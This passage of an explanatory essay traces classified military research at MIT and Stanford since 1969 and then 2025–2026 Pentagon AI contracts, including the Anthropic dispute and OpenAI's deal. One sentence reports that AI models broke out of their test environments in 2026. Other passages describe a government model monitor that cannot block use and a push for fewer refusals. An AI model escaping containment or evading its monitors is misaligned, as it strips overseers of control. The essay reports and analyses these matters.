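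The committee had more trouble defining the campus. It defined the campus as the facilities where education and research involving students take place, and included every MIT facility unless the provost excluded it. It then excluded Lincoln because the laboratory does classified research and controls access. But students have done research for many theses at Lincoln, so it fits the first half of the definition. The reasoning is close to circular, since MIT allows secret work at Lincoln because it is off campus, and the committee treated it as off campus because it does secret work. The committee admitted that its definition might not last, and thought MIT might one day need another closed site for biology.

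### Rules for crossing the boundary

Professors may do secret work at Lincoln or elsewhere, under certain conditions. The committee wanted them to tell their department heads about projects that would temporarily take them away from students, and to tell the provost, at the start of a project, about any work that involved MIT in complicated relationships with other organisations. It also recommended that MIT hold clearances for professors who needed them, and that those professors read classified documents at Lincoln or the Draper Laboratory.

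The rules for students are stricter. Students may take summer jobs at Lincoln, and some arrive at MIT with clearances from earlier work in industry or the military, but the committee treated such jobs as separate from their education. A thesis defence should be open to everyone at MIT. If a sponsor's review of an unclassified thesis is not prompt, students should stay out of that area of research.

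The laboratory's code of conduct, which Transparency International (2021) quoted in an assessment of MIT, also applies to students who work there. It covers interns, research assistants and student advisers as well as employees, and breaking it can end their relationship with the laboratory.

Much of this remains in place. MIT's *14.0 Research Policies and Public and Private Support* still includes the section on open research, and MIT Libraries' *MIT Specifications for Thesis Preparation* tells students to include only findings they may share publicly. It also advises them to allow time for any review by an outside sponsor or agency, so MIT has limited these reviews but not ended them.

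### Four costs of mixing secret and open work

To decide whether MIT should build closed facilities in Cambridge, the committee listed what they would cost:

- Research would split in two. Cleared researchers would see less of their students and colleagues, sealed-off offices and computer systems would keep out foreigners and anyone else without a clearance, and the campus would have two classes of people.
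- MIT would need a second management hierarchy, with clearances for department heads.
- The government would be more likely to classify a student's thesis midway through the research or after its completion.
- Unclassified papers would often need government review because one of the authors also did classified work.

The off-campus site deals with some of these costs much better than with others.

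Keeping secret research off campus spares the campus most of the division between people with clearances and people without them. A foreign student in Cambridge can attend any seminar, and no professor needs a clearance to visit a colleague down the corridor. But MIT as a whole still has two classes of researcher. MIT's *Lincoln Laboratory* lists about 4,500 MIT employees and 475 subcontracted staff at the laboratory in fiscal 2025, and the university gives Lincoln's staff their own appointment category. The isolation may also harm the secret research. At a workshop described in the National Research Council's *National Laboratories and Universities* (2005), Jill Trewhella argued that scientists in closed laboratories should also compete for grants and face peer review in the open, because secret work lacks those checks on quality. She also wanted clear barriers around the secret material.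 A site in another town makes those barriers easy to maintain, but contact with the open scientific community takes more effort.

Putting the laboratory off campus still leaves MIT with a second hierarchy. Lincoln has its own director and security staff, the Pentagon reviews its programme every year, and MIT's executive vice president may delegate business authority to the director. MIT also keeps a security office on the main campus to meet its obligations to the government. The off-campus site avoids the need to clear every department head, but an uncleared head still can't read what a professor has done at Lincoln, and so can't weigh it for a promotion.

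Keeping the laboratory off campus reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the risk that the government will classify a student's thesis. A committee on military research that reported in 1992 thought classification was more likely when the Pentagon paid for the work. It worried most about students at off-campus laboratories and wanted MIT to monitor their work, according to MIT News' *'Openness' Needed in MIT Research*. The 2002 committee's remedy was to close a research area to students once the government had classified a thesis in it, which protects later students but not the first, who has already lost the right to publish.

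An off-campus site is least effective at keeping professors' own papers free of government review. Lincoln's contract requires government approval before the laboratory releases any information, classified or not. A professor who works with Lincoln's staff may therefore have to submit a paper for Pentagon review even if Lincoln did not pay for the research. The 2002 committee called this inconsistent with its own recommendations. It suggested asking the sponsor for a separate fund, free of the contract's restrictions, for joint basic research on campus.

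That problem matters more as Lincoln and the campus work together more closely. Along with the Air Force, they now run the AI Accelerator, which does fundamental research on artificial intelligence for defence. Twenty-three military officers studying at Boston-area universities held fellowships at Lincoln in 2025. That September, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Military Fellows*, cadets worked beside the laboratory's staff at an event on MIT's campus for a Special Operations Command programme. None of this requires secret work in Cambridge, but each joint project creates more papers that might fall under Lincoln's rules. MIT could avoid this problem by keeping the laboratory and the campus apart, but it would then lose much of the benefit of managing the laboratory.

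### Does MIT profit from work it will not house?

Lincoln brought in $1,476 million in fiscal 2025, or 27 percent of MIT's operating revenue, while sponsored research on campus brought in $918 million. A critic could say that MIT receives more money from research it considers too damaging for its campus than from research it is proud to do there.

MIT says it earns nothing from the laboratory. According to MIT News' *MIT Lincoln Laboratory is a workhorse for national security*, the university has run Lincoln "in the national interest" for no fee since the laboratory's founding. This is a good answer to the charge of ordinary profit, because nearly all of the $1,476 million must cover the laboratory's own costs. But reimbursement can include overhead, the kind of income that MIT lost with the Draper Laboratory, and MIT's revenue table does not show how much overhead Lincoln contributes. The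 laboratory's direct purchases from the university are small, at $7.8 million of its $712.7 million in total purchases in 2025.

The answer to the charge of hypocrisy is the same as at Harvard. The 2002 committee objected only to the effects of secrecy on teaching and publication, so keeping secret work off campus is consistent with its position, but this does not answer people who object to the weapons themselves.

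The money is also becoming harder to give up. In 2015 the Air Force renewed the contract for five years with a ceiling of $3.1 billion, MIT News reported. The 2025 renewal also runs for five years, with an option for five more. ExecutiveGov's *MIT Books $12.2B Air Force Contract for Lincoln Lab R&D Center Operation* values it at $12.21 billion up to March 2030. HigherGov's contract record, *FA870225DB002*, lists a ceiling of $26.3 billion, which probably includes the optional years, and shows that the Air Force did not seek competing bids.

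These ceilings are limits on spending, and the Air Force committed only $400,000 at first. At its 2025 revenue, Lincoln would need about $7.4 billion over five years, so the contract leaves a good deal of room for growth. MIT still depends less on military laboratories than it did in 1968, when Lincoln and the Instrumentation Laboratory together made up more than half of its budget.

### Oversight by a few cleared officials

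Ten of the fourteen members of Lincoln's 2025 advisory board, which oversees the laboratory, had held senior posts in the armed forces, the Pentagon, a nuclear weapons laboratory or a defence company. The chairman once ran the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. The board included two serving MIT professors, one of whom was also the university's vice president for research, but no students.

A defender could reply that reviewers need to understand radar and missile defence and be able to get clearances. The 2002 committee thought secret programmes often got worse without rigorous scrutiny by qualified outsiders, and it saw providing that scrutiny as part of MIT's service to the country. Such reviewers can judge the quality of Lincoln's research well, but people who have spent their careers in defence are unlikely to press the question of whether MIT should be doing it at all.

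In 1986 MIT's president, Paul Gray, set up the committee that reported in 1992 and asked it to pay special attention to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme. The committee found that the programme paid for only a minor part of the research on campus but a major part of Lincoln's. MIT's work on the most disputed military project of the decade was therefore concentrated where professors and students could least easily examine it.

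To provide more information, the 1992 committee recommended that outside experts regularly evaluate research and asked MIT to circulate an overview of who funded each department and laboratory. It also said every research assistant's appointment letter should name the agency sponsoring the research and its goals. Lincoln now publishes an annual report describing many projects in detail. This partly meets the Pounds panel's request for fewer secret project descriptions, though the laboratory decides which projects to include.

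On campus, MIT has become less open about research sponsors. In June 2025 it took down the Brown Book, a public record of sponsors and the professors they funded, and said it would publish no more editions. MIT said the change brought its financial reporting into line with "typical practice" and that old editions would remain in its archives. The Tech's *Office of the Vice President of Finance removes access* (2025) quoted a recent graduate, Aaliya Hussain, who thought the Pounds panel, though flawed, had been far more honest and open about disputes over sponsors.

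The removal came while students protesting the war in Gaza were calling on MIT to drop research funded by the Israeli military. The Intercept (2025) reported that the projects at MIT laboratories included work on lasers and swarms of autonomous robots. One critic told The Intercept that MIT had closed two grant databases because students had used them to expose the military ties, but MIT gave a different explanation. The disputed projects were in campus laboratories and had nothing to do with Lincoln. MIT's openness policy gave the protesters little to use against the projects because, like Stanford's, it does not restrict who sponsors research.

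## What the separations changed

Campaigners for openness largely got what they wanted at Stanford and on MIT's main campus. Opponents of weapons research got much less, because the laboratories the two universities gave up kept working for the Pentagon, and professors kept taking its money for open research. Military budgets, the space programme and the law were also changing, so the separations did not cause every change that followed.

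### Where the secret work went

Stanford's ban in April 1969 left its electronics laboratories with about $2 million in contracts they could no longer keep. By the autumn the Systems Techniques Laboratory had closed. Leslie reports that 25 of its staff went to SRI, taking $800,000 in contracts and $300,000 in overhead, and that six others went into business for themselves. If all of the $800,000 paid for secret research, about 40 percent of the banned work moved a couple of miles to SRI, which Stanford's trustees still owned. It is less clear what happened to the other $1.2 million. Some contracts probably ended, and the six who started businesses may have kept others.

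SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts in 1969, which put it third among think tanks and nonprofit research corporations, behind MITRE and just ahead of Rand. Those contracts made up about half of its revenue, compared with nearly two-thirds in 1965. The two shares come from different counts, but they suggest that SRI was already relying less on the military before it separated from Stanford.

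SRI's total revenue is a poor guide to its defence work after 1970 because it does not separate Pentagon funding from other income. The total grew only about 13 percent after inflation between 1969 and 1981, so Pentagon funding could have risen or fallen.

The evidence on the Draper Laboratory is much clearer. In its 1979 annual report, six years after leaving MIT, the laboratory wrote that its "principal endeavor" was still inertial guidance for Air Force and Navy strategic systems. It listed the Trident I and cruise missiles among its projects, according to Wiltshire's Harvard Crimson article, *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*.

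That work has never stopped. Draper's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes the company as the prime contractor for the guidance system of Trident II, the missile on the Navy's ballistic missile submarines. Draper is producing an updated version meant to last into the 2040s and designing a successor for the late 2030s. It has announced a $2.2 billion Navy contract for work on Trident II and the next generation, and Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy funds Trident D5 support in $453M deal to Draper* reports another award for work through 2028. Draper also maintains an instrument in the Air Force's Minuteman III missiles and writes navigation software for a Navy hypersonic missile.

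Independence also let Draper move closer to production. The Pounds panel had wanted MIT's laboratories to stop short of weapons prototypes. Draper now runs a Florida plant designed for classified manufacturing, and in fiscal 2025 it set up a department to manufacture its own products.

Lincoln, the laboratory MIT kept, has also grown. The table compares the three laboratories, with the later figures adjusted for inflation using consumer prices. Draper's early figure is double the $27 million a year it received from the Pentagon, which was half its budget. Lincoln's early figure is the two MIT laboratories' combined $120 million in fiscal 1968 minus Draper's figure.

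| Laboratory | Annual budget or revenue around 1969 | Later revenue | Later revenue in 1969 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI, divested in 1970 | $58 million | $163 million (1981) | about $66 million |
| Draper, divested in 1973 | about $54 million | $942 million (fiscal 2025) | about $109 million |
| Lincoln, kept by MIT | about $66 million | $1,476 million (fiscal 2025) | about $170 million |

Draper has roughly doubled in real terms and Lincoln has grown about two and a half times, though these comparisons are rough and the totals include civilian work, such as Draper's contracts for moon landers. Government demand for a laboratory's work seems to have affected the laboratory's size much more than whether MIT kept it.

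### What the ban left on campus

The new rule barred $2 million, or 12 percent, of the $16.4 million in military contracts that Stanford held in 1969.

*Department of Defense R & D in the University* (Glantz and Albers 1974) reported on every Pentagon contract that Stanford faculty held on February 9, 1971. There were 96 research contracts worth $12.6 million and 15 development contracts worth $1.5 million. The total of $14.1 million is almost exactly what Stanford would have had left if the ban had removed only the secret work. The 1969 and 1971 counts may not cover the same things, but they contain no evidence that the ban drove away open military research.

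The ban therefore removed nearly everything that opponents of secrecy objected to, with little sacrifice, but only about an eighth of what opponents of military research objected to.

The rule also let professors work on projects quite close to weapons. Pentagon officials distinguished research, which creates a technical capability, from development, which puts that capability into a particular military system. One of the 15 development contracts paid for devices that delay a radio signal by using sound waves on the surface of a crystal. A ship or aircraft can use the delay to make an enemy radar misjudge its distance. A trade journal's 1971 issue on electronic warfare mentioned components developed at Stanford as a way to improve these devices. The contract did not require secrecy, so the university had no reason to refuse it under the openness rule.

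In May 1971, two years after the ban, SAILDART's *Civilianizing Research* (1971), a draft essay stored on a Stanford computer, described a "substantial consensus" at Stanford that the university's research was still too military.

By 1990 the Pentagon's share of Stanford's federal research money had shrunk to 16 percent, or $40 million a year. After inflation, that was about a third less than Stanford's military contracts in 1969. According to Stanford News Service's *Panel debates conversion to non-Defense research funding*, the Department of Health and Human Services supplied 46 percent, mostly for medicine. The dean of research, Robert Byer, said the "no secrecy" policy meant that most of the military money paid for basic research that might well have civilian uses. He had an interest in saying so, since defence money had paid for part of his own work on lasers.

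### Two descriptions of the same research

The 1971 count came from the graduate students' course on Stanford's military funding. The students had found that professors and sponsors described the same work differently. The professors' descriptions came from their proposals and comments, and the sponsors' came from the Defense Documentation Center, where the Pentagon official in charge of a project filed a short statement of its purpose.

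In one case, the Army paid the physicist William Spicer to study semiconductors whose atoms are not arranged in a regular pattern. The Army's statement connected this work to night-viewing devices. Spicer answered that "absolutely no connection can be made." He later conceded that a connection was possible, but thought his work was no more likely to help soldiers see in the dark than similar research that a civilian agency might have funded.

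A second case was Stanford's superconducting accelerator, which used an electron beam for physics experiments. The Navy was interested mainly in the large refrigerator that cooled the machine to liquid-helium temperature, because similar cooling might make shipboard radar more compact and efficient. The physicists and the Navy could each describe their own purpose truthfully without mentioning the other's.

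Pentagon officials explained the differences in a September 1971 paper, pointing out that none of their current brochures asked professors to explain the military value of a proposal. Officials wrote that part themselves, for internal screening. Edward Reilley, a senior Pentagon research official, also told the journal Science that asking professors to do it would "advertise" the military's weaknesses.

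Glantz and Albers found that scientists chose their methods and reported their results objectively, and that the military influenced research earlier, when it decided which proposals to fund. The Pentagon funded a proposal only if outside scientists approved its quality and a military laboratory judged that it would help with a known need. It received four to ten proposals for each one it could fund, so it rarely had to ask researchers to change direction.

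Noam Chomsky has argued the opposite. In a 2016 conversation, which a reprint of the article quotes and disputes, he said that the military "didn't care" what university researchers were doing, and that the Pentagon was mainly a way to spend public money on developing high-technology industry. Many of the researchers never encountered a military demand, which fits his account. The approval procedure fits Glantz and Albers's account better, but some of their evidence comes from officials' statements about the research. Congress was pressing the Pentagon to prove that its research had military uses, so officials had reason to exaggerate them. Robert Mace, who ran the Army research office's physics division, denied this and told the students that the statements merely put existing practice in writing.

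The survey also found a limit to Stanford's openness. Before recommending a contract, an official had to certify that it met a requirement listed in a secret document. A Stanford student could read a professor's proposal, attend the seminars and see the results without being able to find out exactly why the Pentagon was paying. The openness rule covers what happens at the university, so it cannot make the sponsor's plans public.

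### Students and staff after the split

People continued to move between MIT and Draper, and the arrangement became more formal. The Pounds panel had asked MIT to expand the educational links between the campus and its two special laboratories. Draper started a fellowship programme for graduate students in 1973, the year it left MIT.

At the end of the 1970s, a third of Draper's board members had ties to MIT, according to Wiltshire, and more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research at the laboratory in the previous year. The MIT catalogue described Draper's work to students as "guidance control of aerospace and marine vehicles", while the laboratory's annual report named the missiles. John Stewart, a graduate student in MIT's technology and policy programme, thought students should know more about the moral implications of working there.

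By 2002 the laboratory was supporting fifty to sixty MIT graduate students as Draper Fellows, each with one supervisor from the faculty and one from the laboratory. Chan and colleagues also found that Draper was giving universities about $2 million a year for research, of which about $1.7 million went to MIT. Most of Draper's research and buildings were unclassified, with small secured areas for secret projects, which made it easier for students to work there without a clearance.

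The programme has since spread to other universities. Draper counted 99 graduate students from 18 institutions in fiscal 2025. In a separate announcement, it gave a figure of more than 150, with MIT the largest source, and said it eventually aimed for 250. Draper also hired 248 interns and other student workers in fiscal 2025, and about two-thirds of its new hires came from schools outside the Boston area. MIT has become less important as a source of staff, but the two institutions remain close. They set up a new fellowship for MIT students in 2025, according to the MIT Center for Quantum Engineering's *Draper Quantum Fellowship*. Draper's corporation, a larger body than its board, includes the MIT professors Edward Crawley and Daniel Hastings and a former director of Lincoln Laboratory, Eric Evans.

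Howard Johnson had mainly wanted MIT to stop being responsible for weapons designers' projects, and it did stop. MIT's contact with the designers continued, which would count as a failure if the goal had been to end it. A student can now learn missile guidance from Draper's engineers without MIT holding the contract.

Stanford's separation from SRI was messier. In February 1971 an antiwar group called the Inquisition published an open letter accusing SRI of using Stanford's Computation Center for war research. According to the group's flyers, SRI was running a simulation called GAMUT-H, which worked out how to deploy helicopters, troops and artillery quickly in an amphibious assault. The group called this "directly applicable in Indochina". Protesters seized the centre for three hours, and the police arrested 12 people. The provost, William Miller, then announced that SRI had stopped using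 the centre and that Stanford would publish information about the centre's outside users. A3M Reunion's *Laos Invasion* lists the flyers and the university's replies.

SRI had legally separated from Stanford the year before, but it could still buy time on the university's computer, as other outside organisations did. The students who had fought for the openness rule had not foreseen this. Stanford had dealt with research contracts and ownership, but it still needed a rule for shared equipment.

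### Who could still refuse a project

MIT had weak control over the Instrumentation Laboratory for most of the 1960s, but in 1970 it was able to delay a proposal for the Trident I missile. It stopped using that power once it had decided to separate from the laboratory, and lost it in 1973. People from MIT held a third of the board of Draper, the newly independent laboratory, but they could not apply the university's weapons policy there because a director's duty is to the corporation. In its annual report, the company now says it "answers only to our customers".

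Chomsky was right that a divested laboratory would carry on as before, but less right that its work would be out of sight. Draper publishes an annual report that names its missile programmes, and protesters made use of it. At the time of Wiltshire's article, a local residents' group called Ailanthus was handing out leaflets at the laboratory every Monday. But the protesters had no committee to appeal to, and MIT students could no longer press their president to stop a Draper contract.

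Stanford gave up its power to choose SRI's directors, but the dispute over the computer suggests that the university still had some influence where SRI needed something from it. Even that is uncertain, because SRI may already have been planning to leave. The form that closed its account took effect on February 9, 1971, the day after the Inquisition's letter, but carries a date in July 1970.

MIT can still turn down work at Lincoln, which it cannot do at Draper. Chan and colleagues wanted MIT to use its position to protect Lincoln's quality and independence, which is different from deciding which weapons a university should help build. Without a test of how close a project is to a weapon, MIT would have few grounds for refusing the project.

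MIT therefore has more influence over Lincoln than over Draper, but mainly over the quality of the work. Lincoln's record contains little evidence that university ownership makes a laboratory less military.

### The Mansfield Amendment, Apollo and military budgets

Some changes that look like results of the protests had other causes. The most important cause was probably the Mansfield Amendment, which Congress attached to the military procurement law for fiscal 1970, the year of MIT's trial of civilian work. It barred the Pentagon from spending money authorised by that law on "any research project or study" without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". It did not mention universities or secrecy.

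Stanford's openness rule barred secret research, most of which had an obvious military purpose, while the amendment threatened open research whose military purpose was hard to show. The amendment therefore cannot explain why secret contracts left Stanford. It also posed little danger to Draper, which designed missile guidance, and gave the laboratory's sponsors no reason to leave.

People disagreed about how much the amendment did. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981), an article by a Berkeley group in *Science for the People*, a magazine for politically active scientists, says it had an immediate effect and forced the Pentagon to do more research in its own laboratories. Glantz and Albers found that it made little difference to the kind of work the Pentagon paid for at Stanford. Most of the contracts in their survey had begun before the amendment and already met its test. Both accounts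 could be correct, because some universities may have depended more than Stanford on research without a clear military use. Stanford's contracts were also counted less than two years after the law passed, which is early to judge its effects.

Congress soon replaced the strict wording with a test of whether a project had "in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, a potential relationship" to military needs. In 1979 the Carter administration read this test broadly enough to cover almost any basic research. By 1980 George Gamota, who had led the Pentagon's effort to repair its ties with universities, could answer "No, absolutely not" when people asked whether the amendment had stopped the Pentagon from supporting basic research. Like Michigan's clause against research that could kill or maim, the amendment required officials to judge what research was for, and it weakened once the war was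 over.

The Pentagon's budget also affected how much military money universities received. Its spending on basic research peaked in 1965–66, before any of the major separations, and had fallen by almost half in real terms by the mid-1970s. A university that lost military money in those years might have lost it even without protests. In about three years from 1976, Pentagon support for basic research at universities rose by nearly 70 percent, compared with about 30 percent for its basic research overall. In 1980 The New York Times described MIT, Stanford, Cornell and Berkeley as "elbowing one another" for part of a $200 million programme on faster integrated circuits. MIT, Stanford and Cornell had each given up a military laboratory in the previous decade or so, but those decisions did not stop them from competing for this money.

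The end of the Apollo programme explains much of what happened at Draper. NASA's funding was going to shrink whoever owned the laboratory, so divestiture alone does not explain why Draper became more military. Draper had more than 2,000 staff at its Apollo peak. That number fell at one point to around 1,400, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Draper Lab, Massachusetts*, before recent growth in defence work took it past 2,500.

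### How historians and participants judged the results

Leslie is hard on the Stanford movement. He writes that the campus greeted the plan to sell SRI with relief and seemed "more interested in peace at home than in Indochina". In his account, the radicals ran out of constructive ideas and turned to breaking windows, while liberal professors passed predictable resolutions and lost confidence that changing Stanford would change the world. He quotes William Rambo's remark that the occupation of the Applied Electronics Laboratory ended with the "moral stature of a car theft", and calls it a fair epitaph for the student movement.

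That judgement fits the events of 1970 and 1971 better than it fits the research rules. Rambo was defending a laboratory that the protesters had closed, and the ban they helped win has outlasted the movement by half a century. Leslie's own figures support the narrower criticism that much of the banned work moved to SRI and most of the military money stayed.

Glantz and Albers wrote that both opponents and defenders of military research paid too little attention to how the whole system of funding influenced the subjects that scientists chose. Opponents asked whether particular scientists should refuse military work, and defenders replied that those scientists were doing honest research. Stanford's rule did not address the influence of the funding system, because it applied to contracts one at a time.

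The Berkeley group gave the protesters more credit than Leslie does. Its members thought criticism from students and colleagues had lowered the status of military work, and that Jason, a group of academic physicists who advise the Pentagon, had struggled to recruit for much of the 1970s. But they thought the gains were temporary, and they saw the Mansfield Amendment as an example of a reform that weakened once political pressure faded. They were campaigners who wanted a new movement, so they had reason to stress both the earlier success and its reversal.

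Draper's managers remember the split as a success. Its chief executive, Jerry Wohletz, calls independence a "monumental step" in the company's *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023). This view is reasonable for the laboratory, since it kept its sponsors, its staff and its neighbours at MIT.

People at Stanford never stopped arguing about which subjects to research, as opposed to whether research could be secret, though fewer took part. At a 1991 forum on military funding, the computer scientist Barbara Simons recalled a colleague whose robot research could have been used equally well for a smart wheelchair, but "no one is funding a smart wheelchair". John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, replied that his field might have had little money in its early years without the Pentagon, and that he did not want non-scientists to decide which science got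 done. The forum drew fewer than two dozen people, compared with the 8,000 who had gathered in April 1969.

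## Classified work at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The early AI research that John McCarthy had in mind in 1991 took place mainly at universities. By 2025 the Pentagon was buying AI from private companies that had built it for other customers. That July it hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). By March 2026 the government had labelled Anthropic a security risk, after the company refused to let the military use its model for every lawful purpose. In May the Pentagon announced that eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, would run their AI on its classified networks.

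### What the work consists of

A company trains a model and hands over a copy, and the Pentagon or one of its contractors runs it on a classified network, a government network for secret information that is cut off from the public internet. The public knows most about Anthropic's model, Claude, because the company later had to describe the arrangement in court. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic cannot see what military users type and cannot alter the model or shut it down. The copy does not change with use. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before anyone relies on it in operations.

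Claude Gov, the version for national security users, also has weaker safeguards than the commercial one. The commercial Claude has software that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes step in. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot stop anything. Anthropic's rules about military use were therefore, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit".

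Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. When Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began, Claude was the only AI model permitted to run on classified networks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic sues Pentagon, Trump administration over "supply chain risk" designation*. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran.

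Under a contract amendment dated February 27, 2026, OpenAI will also place engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its system. The engineers may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces around the world, much as Lincoln Laboratory's staff once went to Vietnam to demonstrate radar. The amendment is among more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing.

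Under the July 2025 contracts, the companies may receive test data for military tasks and briefings on missions, threats and the Pentagon's plans for AI. In return, they tell officials how well their models perform and what they expect the next ones to do. Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. All four companies agreed to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to this, telling The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. Some of the briefings take place in classified settings, so outside experts may never be able to compare a company's private forecasts with its public ones.

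The Pentagon wants to go further and let companies train models on classified data, according to The Decoder, which cited an MIT Technology Review report based on a defence official's account. At the time of the report, models could process classified documents but not be trained on them. A model trained on a classified report may repeat parts of it to a user who has no right to know them, whereas a model that only processes the report retains nothing after the session ends. A model trained this way would presumably be classified itself. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see any of it. Officials planned to test the method on unclassified data first.

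Secrecy also extends to the safety measures that protect the models. Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, after models had broken out of their test environments. Lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". There are good reasons to hide a defence's details from people who want to defeat it, but secrecy also prevents independent researchers from checking whether it works.

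### How a company becomes eligible

The government clears companies as well as people. The rules for companies are in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, which became a federal regulation in 2021. To get a facility clearance, a company needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it for work that requires access to classified information. The company must also be an American legal entity with a record of lawful conduct, and no foreign owner may be in a position to gain access to its classified work.

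The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors for the Pentagon, granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month process. Anthropic's restrictions on military use were already in force, which Lin took as a sign that the Pentagon had not considered the restrictions a security risk. The clearance covered the company, but its software needed separate approvals.

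When a company holds its own security clearance, some of its executives must be cleared to the same level, including the senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats. Other directors can stay uncleared if the board formally excludes them from classified information and from influence over classified contracts. The senior manager can therefore learn about the classified work, while much of the board and nearly all the staff may know very little about it.

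A large company can instead put its classified work in a subsidiary. The government decides whether the parent needs a clearance too. If the parent does not need one, its directors formally resolve that it will have no access to the subsidiary's classified information. This spares most of the parent's people from the security rules, but it prevents them from reviewing work that the parent owns. The exclusion could be awkward at an AI company, because the parent would normally train the models that its subsidiary supplied.

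Foreign ownership requires further measures, which become stricter as the owner's power grows. If a foreign investor holds shares but cannot appoint a director, a board resolution denying it access to classified information may be enough. If the investor has a seat on the board, the company needs a security control agreement, which adds cleared American directors from outside the company to oversee the classified work. If a foreign owner controls the company, the government can require a special security agreement, and in most cases it must then make a separate finding before the company can see the most sensitive material. The strictest arrangements are the proxy agreement and the voting trust, under which cleared Americans take over nearly all of the owner's voting rights.

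### The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The July 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million each and paid for prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Later amendments added products whose descriptions the government blacked out.

In the autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic's policy for the military already permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to give up most of the remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance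 of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be very grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models would weaken the argument about weapons but probably strengthen the one about surveillance.

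Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised such objections and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential to national security, and force Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

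Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This threatened Anthropic much more than losing a $200 million contract. Anthropic told an appeals court that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

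On March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo that provided the government's whole rationale for the label. In it he called Anthropic hostile and warned that it could disable or alter Claude during military operations. On the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth's formal letter reached Anthropic that day.

The memo also accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in operational decisions. Michael later traced the accusation to a meeting on December 4, when Anthropic's leaders offered to make exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called to ask permission. Anthropic meant this as a concession, but a commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a company's approval.

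### OpenAI and the May 2026 agreements

OpenAI finalised its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI said it would not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. It soon had to revise the original wording, which would have allowed the uses Anthropic feared, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over “supply chain risk” designation*. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned and wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

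Outsiders cannot easily judge how firm OpenAI's limits are. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement includes all three, but the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment. The Decoder, in *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*, reported that legal experts doubted the limits would mean much without explicit exceptions in the contract. Amodei called the agreement "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, though he was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place.

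The records also contain a dispute over how often the model should refuse requests. AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, and the models keep this training when they run on a network that the developer can't see. Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that one version of OpenAI's contract called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this was a draft and that the final contract has no such clause. The Intercept had asked only for final documents. A government lawyer confirmed that this was one, then hours later told the reporters to disregard the confirmation.

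The Pentagon had a practical reason to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But if a company cannot watch how customers use its model, the refusals trained into the model may be the only limit that works without the customer's cooperation.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, SpaceX (which had by then absorbed xAI), Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. The companies would put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI's agreement was the one it had already made, Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and some of the others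 had yet to sign a formal contract. Nvidia was supplying its Nemotron models, not its chips.

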